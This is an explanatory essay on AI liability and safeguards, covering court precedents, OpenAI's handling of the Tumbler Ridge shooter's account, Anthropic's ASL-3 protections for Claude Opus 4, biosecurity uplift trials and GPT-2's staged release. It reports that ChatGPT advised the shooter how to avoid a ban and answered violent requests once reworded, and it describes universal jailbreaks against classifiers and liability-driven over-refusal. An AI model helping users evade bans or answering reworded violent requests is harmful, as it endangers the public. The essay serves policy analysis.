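In 1988 two people foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate mushrooms that the book had wrongly led them to think were safe, and became so sick that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. The federal appeals court held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that the publisher had no duty to check whether the guide was accurate. The judges worried that liability would make authors afraid to write about cutting trees or keeping bees.

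Tone treats *Winter* as the natural model for chatbots. American courts have rejected similar suits over the game Dungeons & Dragons, an Ozzy Osbourne song, a nursing textbook and a Netflix series. Tone argues that the law should treat a chatbot's general information like information in a book, or like advice from a stranger, which an adult is free to ignore.

This argument works for many everyday questions but is weaker for weapons. The foragers chose to trust the guide, whereas the victims of a biological attack would have no chance to ignore the instructions the attacker followed. Checking the facts would also have made the mushroom guide safer, but it cannot make a virus protocol safer, because the protocol is dangerous when it is accurate.

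Tone argues separately that a developer cannot foresee harm to other people. If someone publishes a guide that tells a terrorist group how to blow up a specific building in Washington, an attack on that building is easy to foresee. A developer whose model can explain almost anything has much less reason to expect that attack, even if a user gets the same information from it. Tone accepts that repeated warnings about misuse could help a plaintiff, but they would not show an intent to cause harm, which the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin* admitted.

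To decide foreseeability, Conway instead asked whether releasing the app created a general risk, without requiring the company to predict what would happen to Sewell. Both approaches make sense, because Schauer's distinction between a single speech act and a whole class of them applies to users too. A court will rarely find a developer liable if it looks at individual users, but may find it liable for nearly everything if it looks at all users together.

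If courts choose the second approach, Tone expects developers to block some of the most useful subjects. People would lose help with a leaky roof, a possible cavity or the choice of chemicals for cleaning a bathroom, because they act on such answers and can get hurt. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought such suits might even destroy the AI industry, although he considered it equally possible that early wins like Garcia's were giving plaintiffs false hope.

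The Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Smith v. California* (1959), a case Barthold relies on. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop. The justices reasoned that if a bookseller had to answer for the contents of every book, he would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well.

OpenAI's changes so far are narrower than Tone predicted. The company has added parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. These mostly affect the users and topics in the lawsuits. But the largest cases are still undecided, and a company that had just lost one might restrict its outputs more broadly.

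### Who pays, and for what

Liability after harm works best when there are few victims and the defendant can afford to pay them. In the Raine case, lawyers can argue about what ChatGPT did to a particular person using the whole conversation, which is far better evidence than any developer has in advance. Large technology companies can also pay a great deal. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts the settlement Meta agreed to in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media at $18 billion. But courts are slow. Garcia waited almost two years after her son's death for a settlement, and developers may replace their models several times in that time.

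Salib's objection, that no company could pay the damages from a pandemic, holds even for companies as large as Meta. If an epidemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A payment as large as Meta's would give each family $18,000. The families might not get even that, because they would have to prove which model had helped the attacker. The attacker could have used several, including open-weight models, for which there is no central record of conversations.

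Numbers also help illustrate Salib's point about deterrence. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one in 10,000 chance of enabling that epidemic. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but it would cost the company more than its own expected loss. Its managers might still buy it out of conscience or fear for the company's reputation, but not because of the threat of damages.

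For ordinary dual-use questions, liability instead encourages developers to refuse too often. A developer may earn a few cents from an answer that helps a scientist finish a vaccine, while most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. If the same answer contributes to an injury, the developer could owe millions. Nobody is likely to win damages because a model refused to answer and a vaccine arrived late. Broad liability could therefore make developers too cautious about small risks without making them cautious enough about the largest one.

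Lawsuits can also restrict a model's users directly. In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered it to stay locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That order concerned one man and a danger the woman described as immediate. Some of the eight states have asked courts for a much broader restriction, which would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This would restrict a capability because of what it might lead to, which is much closer to *Gitlow* than to compensating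 people for past injuries.

How strongly liability pushes developers toward early restriction depends on the rule courts adopt. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from a defective model however careful it had been, so refusing all questions on a subject might be its cheapest protection. Under a negligence rule, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for the rare attack that got past them, so it could answer more questions. But a jury would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, including whether the developer should have blocked the answer before it had any sign that the user was dangerous.

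## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a company applies a threshold of imminent harm

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in the small mining town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

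OpenAI applied a rule much like the imminence test when it decided not to report her. The company had written the rule itself, and no law required it to wait until harm was imminent before reporting.

### The decision in June 2025

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm that now represents victims. Company leaders decided that the case did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm (Mother Jones, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave much the same explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

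The victims' lawyers claim that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who says that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that they define the standards for referrals, and that public relations played no part. No court has tested either account.

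The two sides may disagree more about the rule than the threat, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. The banned conversations discussed an attack on a famous mall, according to The Canadian Press (2026). US prosecutors allege that in January 2026 the shooter asked an online acquaintance whether he would report her if she chose her old school instead. If so, she probably had not settled on the school when OpenAI reviewed her account, eight months before the attack. OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, in which case the rule was at fault.

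### How the wording changed

OpenAI first described the rule publicly in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, two months after the ban. After the shooting, it gave 1130 NewsRadio the wording it said it had applied to the account. It restated the rule in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Date of the statement | Danger required | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | It "may refer" the case to the police |
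| February 2026, about the June 2025 decision | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | It did not refer the account |
| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" |

The April version drops the words "serious physical" and sounds less optional, but the larger change is in how OpenAI applies the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help judge difficult cases. By her account, this work began some months before her letter, and so before the shooting. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

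That last statement is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent." In *Hess*, the Supreme Court thought "later" was too remote, and this attack was eight months away. If a user never mentions a time, reviewers have little evidence that violence is close and must mostly judge how dangerous the person seems. OpenAI still uses the word "imminent" but has loosened the test, much as judges did with "clear and present danger."

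### Banning a user and reporting one

OpenAI banned her account early because she had broken its usage policy, and the ban did not require an imminent attack. OpenAI applied that requirement only to its separate decision about whether to report her to the police.

OpenAI has good reasons to demand more evidence for a police report than for a ban. A banned user loses a product, can appeal to the company, and can usually find another chatbot. A reported user may face police, who can search a home, seize guns or take someone to a hospital by force. OpenAI cannot take the information back once the police have it. The company also knows little about its users beyond what they type, so it may struggle to tell a crime novelist from someone planning a crime.

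However, these are reasons for requiring strong evidence, and they don't show that the attack must also be imminent. A developer could require a credible threat without requiring an imminent one. That would still protect the novelist, as long as the reviewers were good at recognizing fiction.

Brandeis also favored waiting because other people could answer a dangerous speaker before anyone acted. That reasoning works poorly for a private chatbot conversation like Van Rootselaar's, because nobody else could have argued with her about what she typed. Mother Jones points out that the public can notice and report a worrying post on social media, but usually only the AI company can see what someone tells its chatbot.

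Waiting for a danger to become imminent also makes sense only if someone keeps watching. OpenAI banned the attacker's account, and she opened a second one. The company had a system for catching banned users who returned, but O'Leary wrote that it discovered the second account only after her name became public. By banning her without telling anyone, OpenAI gave up its best way to monitor her and left nobody else to do it. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

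Even a company that is still monitoring a user may not recognize when harm is imminent. Three minutes before the Florida State University shooting began, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, according to chat logs obtained by a local television station. A new gun owner might ask the same thing. The accused gunman's earlier conversations, which included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court, were much better evidence of danger, but they did not show that the danger was imminent.

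### Whether a report would have helped

British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That is possible, but the police already knew a good deal about the shooter. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily. Officers had also taken guns from the home and later returned them to their owner.

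This history makes it less likely that one more warning would have changed anything. But OpenAI knew about the violent conversations and the police knew about the fire and the guns, so neither had all of this information. A relative said the guns were returned about a month before the attack. Officers who had read the conversations might have fought harder to keep the guns. Authorities said early on that the shooter had used other guns, though a court filing reported in November 2026 claims that one of the returned guns was used in the shooting.

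Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, exist partly to put such pieces together. If a developer could refer a worrying user to one of these teams, it might reasonably do so earlier than it would call for armed officers. The team would still learn private things about the user, but it could look into their circumstances before deciding whether the police needed to act.

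### What Canadian authorities asked for

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

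Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the attack and asked for a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which the company agreed to set up. Canadian authorities also promised national rules that would require technology companies to report threats. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under a broader law on online harms. A reporting law would move the choice of threshold from the company to legislators, who would have to decide how close or how likely an attack must be before a company has to report it.

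Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. They accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding the attack. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat records, although the RCMP says every company has complied with its requests in the criminal investigation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

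### The cost of a lower threshold

In June 2025, reviewers had to judge the shooter's account among many others, without knowing which user would act. The account stands out more now that the shooting has happened, though some employees wanted to call the police at the time. Their concern about this account doesn't show how often colleagues felt the same about users who never hurt anyone.

Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement from the published numbers. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gave no breakdown, and outsiders don't know how many accounts reviewers considered or how many referrals uncovered a real plan. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of the year but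 no count of violence referrals. The child-safety reports are mostly a poor guide to violence referrals, because someone who finds an image of child abuse does not have to predict what its owner will do next.

Suppose a lower threshold raised the number of violence referrals from 200 to 2,000 a quarter, and the extra 1,800 included one person who would otherwise have carried out an attack. The police would look into 1,799 people who would never have done so for a chance to stop the one who would. Many people would accept that to save eight lives if officers only checked records and made a few phone calls. They might not if armed officers went to every door, because some of those visits would go badly. These figures are invented, and the extra referrals might include no attackers.

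OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that referring too many users to police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have sometimes responded badly to genuine warnings. He still thinks companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

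Mistaken bans are easier to correct than mistaken reports to the police. A user who wins an appeal gets the account back, but someone wrongly reported may never learn why the police came, and the police may keep the record. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, most of them probably for reasons unrelated to violence. It reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded.

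Privacy also matters to people who are never reported. If users believe that a company may report their angry or frightening thoughts to the police, some will stop confiding in its chatbot, including some whom it might have persuaded to seek help. Others will move to services that keep no readable messages. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* discusses Signal, a messaging app so private that even its president cannot know what crimes people discuss on it. Society tolerates that risk to protect private conversation, but has not yet decided whether conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection.

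### Whether ChatGPT's answers contributed

OpenAI has not published the conversations. Much of what the public knows about them comes from Mark Follman, an editor at Mother Jones. He said he had reviewed "significant portions" of them, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Follman's article does not describe its sources, and the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

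Follman reported that when she used her second account to describe the ban, ChatGPT explained why the system had flagged her and advised her how to avoid it happening again. It refused some violent requests but answered after she reworded them. On the day of the attack, she asked it about the timing of school shootings. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report alleging that ChatGPT also helped her with 3D-printed gun accessories. The FBI says her rifle had a 3D-printed grip, but that alone does not show that she used ChatGPT to make it.

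If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT gave answers that OpenAI's own policy was meant to prevent. It is not known whether she would have attacked without them, or whether they made the attack deadlier. They may have added little to her ability to carry it out, since she had already practiced with several guns, and prosecutors allege that the online acquaintance gave her advice and money. ChatGPT may have had more effect on her willingness to act. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, says some vulnerable people now turn to chatbots for validation and also come away with a plan, though she was speaking generally. It is also not known whether OpenAI's automated systems ever flagged the second account.

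OpenAI has restricted ChatGPT's answers without waiting for this evidence. In October 2026 it announced limits on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks, even where the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny reports that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as someone looking for a model to copy. The limits are closer to Sanford's reasoning in *Gitlow* than to an imminence rule. OpenAI also said that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs, ChatGPT would be more cautious with any information that could be misused. The second rule would affect fewer harmless people, but a user who had learned to hide the signs could evade it.

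## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account because of what one person had typed. A developer can also assess how dangerous a model is before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 and added new safeguards to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

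### How Anthropic reached its decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, had already set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model would cross it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. A model over the threshold needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to make the model harder to misuse or steal.

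According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy also required the company to apply the stronger protections if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Most of the tests Anthropic then ran on the model were "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails at something easier. Showing that a model has the ability is harder and usually requires a trial with people. Anthropic ran one such trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. All participants still made critical errors.

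Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below the lower figure, but the company thought it was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. Each average had a margin of 13 points, and if both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3.

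The other tests gave mixed results. In its best of five attempts at one virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous ability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the threshold for concern of 27, and an older Claude model had beaten them on 18. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard."

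The company measured all of this against what people could have done with the tools of 2023. If the baseline were the latest rival model, every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others, and the danger could grow even though no single model added much. But a developer using the 2023 baseline may block help that users can easily get elsewhere.

### What the safeguards did

Anthropic trained the safety classifiers for Opus 4 on artificial examples of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses in between. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on stopping sustained help. The classifiers often blocked single facts too, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, although Anthropic was not trying to hide these.

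The main worry was a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. But the challenge used an earlier system. The classifiers Anthropic released with Opus 4 were smaller and meant to produce fewer false positives, so they may have been easier to beat.

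Classifiers cannot stop someone who steals the model's parameters and runs a private copy. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the parameters, and the company limited how fast data could leave its systems so that copying such a large file would take a long time. Anthropic let some organizations use Opus 4 without the classifiers after checking who they were and how they protected their data.

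A vaccine researcher lost much less under this arrangement than under the block on almost all biology questions that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 a year later. The safeguards also allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4, since its policy prohibited releasing such a model without safeguards.

### OpenAI's argument from small steps

OpenAI's written threshold was similar. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was treating the agent as High although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice in this way. It had not given that rating to any earlier product, according to Fortune (2025).

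OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the rating because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but the company believed that several together could push a model over it. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before might never notice that it had become dangerous. It also means that once a model is close, almost any improvement in the next one is enough to justify the rating.

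The improvement in ChatGPT agent was modest. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the typical scientist with a PhD. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but they also found errors that could make a user with some experience lose months of work.

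OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers that were always on. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

The High rating has since become routine. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5 and, in August 2026, to new versions of GPT-5.6 in both biology and cybersecurity. The framework commits the company to safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk from such models, but outside testers sometimes find gaps in them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full safeguards had refused all such requests, and OpenAI then supplied a new variant that also refused them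 all.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof much where Sanford put it in *Gitlow*, because the restriction applies when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic would have lost easily under Holmes's test of a present danger, because it knew of no attacker or planned attack, and even the people in its trial who had Claude's help made critical errors.

However, Anthropic could exempt a model from its restriction after testing it, and Gitlow's manifesto had no similar route to exemption. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released alongside Opus 4, and decided that it did not need ASL-3 protections. It said it might remove them from Opus 4 as well if further tests showed that model was below the threshold. This resembles the presumption of danger in Brandeis's *Whitney* opinion, which a defendant could rebut, except that Anthropic itself sets the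 threshold, runs the tests and judges the results.

Clearing a model also gets harder as models improve, because a test can rule out danger only if the model fails it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. Opus 4 beat the average expert on one virology test, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with only its ordinary protections. When a model passes every easy test, a developer can clear it only through slow and expensive trials with human participants. If nobody runs those trials, the safeguards stay on even if the model is not dangerous.

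Anthropic wrote that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics," and did not try to justify its decision with the kind of calculation the *Dennis* formula calls for.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 trial in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude's help. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial.

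*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a common laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants received no instruction and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

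Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). This result was far less alarming than that of Anthropic's planning trial. Opus 4 was one of the available models, so the trial comes close to testing the company's decision directly. The results provide no evidence that Opus 4 gave novices significant help in the laboratory.

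They don't rule it out either, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing human cells about six days sooner. The top of the plausible range for success is just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure was for scores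 on a written plan.

Another study from the same month found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better than the novices using them. That suggests a written test mostly measures the model's ability, since a novice can do well by copying its answer. In a laboratory, the novice also has to notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

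### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The beginners in the laboratory study may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells or keep equipment sterile. A better chatbot would not help them much with that, which would support the view that tacit knowledge protects the public from amateurs. But they may also have failed because the models gave them bad advice, which is easier for developers to fix.

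In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked into this with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, joining pieces of DNA into two larger molecules. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

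| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group who got this far |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made both molecules correctly | 12 |

Choosing the right pieces takes no manual skill, because they can be identified from the DNA sequences. Of the 29 people who began the bench work with the right pieces and method, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, a high rate for beginners without a teacher. It may slightly overstate beginners' ability, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and had answered poorly worded questions badly. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift.

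*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure liquids or keep a sample sterile within weeks, but may need years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But the low completion rates show that the later steps were hard for nearly everyone. Both articles also come from SecureBio, whose work is to warn about such risks.

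### Current models and trained biologists

The evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from tests that did not involve beginners doing lab work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

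An experienced biologist could supply a hint like that and a beginner could not, so models may help trained people more. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write plans with and without its models. Those with a model earned 64 percent of the available points, against 37 percent for those with only the internet. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Trained people also have the manual skills that the novices lacked. There are far fewer of them than novices, but a safeguard designed around novices could miss the people closest to succeeding.

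Newer models may also depend less on a person's laboratory skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, including changes to the DNA of harmless organisms. If a model could reliably direct laboratory robots, a trial of how well students handle a pipette would be a poor measure of the danger. But simulated equipment doesn't spill or get contaminated, so a good score in a simulation may overstate what the model could do in a real laboratory.

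SecureBio found no sudden jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities compared with earlier models. That is only mildly reassuring, because those models were already very capable and OpenAI itself argued that small increases add up.

### Why the absence of attacks proves little

Nobody has publicly shown that a chatbot helped cause a biological catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the companies were too cautious, because such catastrophes were rare to begin with.

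Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1 percent a year without AI, and we want to know whether models have doubled it to 2 percent. The chance of three years without an attack is about 97 percent if they haven't and 94 percent if they have, so three such years are very weak evidence either way. They are good evidence only against much more extreme claims. If models raised the chance of an attack to 50 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would be one in eight.

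The lack of reported attacks may also be partly due to the safeguards, which could have stopped or deterred someone. A failed attempt may never become public, and one that began this year may still be under way. For the same reasons, a company cannot cite the lack of reported attacks as proof that its safeguards work.

### Whether the companies overstate the danger

Critics of the companies have a fair case. Both companies relied heavily on written tests, and the one large laboratory trial suggests, as Hong and colleagues themselves conclude, that such tests exaggerate what a beginner can do. More uplift also need not mean proportionally more attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Companies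 also advertise their product's abilities when they call it dangerously capable.

Anthropic concedes that AI and biological weapons belong among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is. It defends its safeguards by arguing that the harm could be enormous and that models are improving quickly.

The usual reply to the critics is that tests lag behind the models. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and the laboratory results came out in February 2026. If the company had waited for them, the model would have gone without the new safeguards for nine months, and the results would still have been too uncertain to settle the question. When Rodriguez and colleagues explained much of the failure in November 2026, the models in the trial were well over a year old.

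That is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but developers could use it to justify any restriction indefinitely, because there will always be a newer model that nobody has tested in a laboratory. It was most convincing for Opus 4, where the classifiers aimed to block only a narrow range of answers and vetted scientists could get an exemption. The companies could get better evidence by funding a larger laboratory trial that uses current models and includes some participants with lab experience.

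## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: when a release cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could tighten or loosen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as new evidence came in, because the model runs on computers the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, usually called its weights, gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model in private and retrain it, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

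OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-2 in 2019 and with gpt-oss in 2025. It released GPT-2 in stages and watched how people used each version. Before it released gpt-oss, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening in plausible prose, though it did badly on technical subjects and sometimes made factual errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

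OpenAI restricted GPT-2 before anyone had misused it. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that few would do so at first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then published larger versions over nine months.

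| Date | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Others could probably reproduce the full model |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model as good as this one |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The last finding came largely from watching websites and anonymous forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI saw no one writing code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn some of the interest it feared. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder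 to observe.

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which also released a language model in stages. He praised OpenAI's intentions but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them.

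Etzioni's doubt seems fair for this model. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once generated text was more reliable. Most of the harms it feared also depended on deceiving readers, so Brandeis's remedy of more speech would often have helped. But the nine quiet months do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, because the public did not yet have it.

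### What the delay bought

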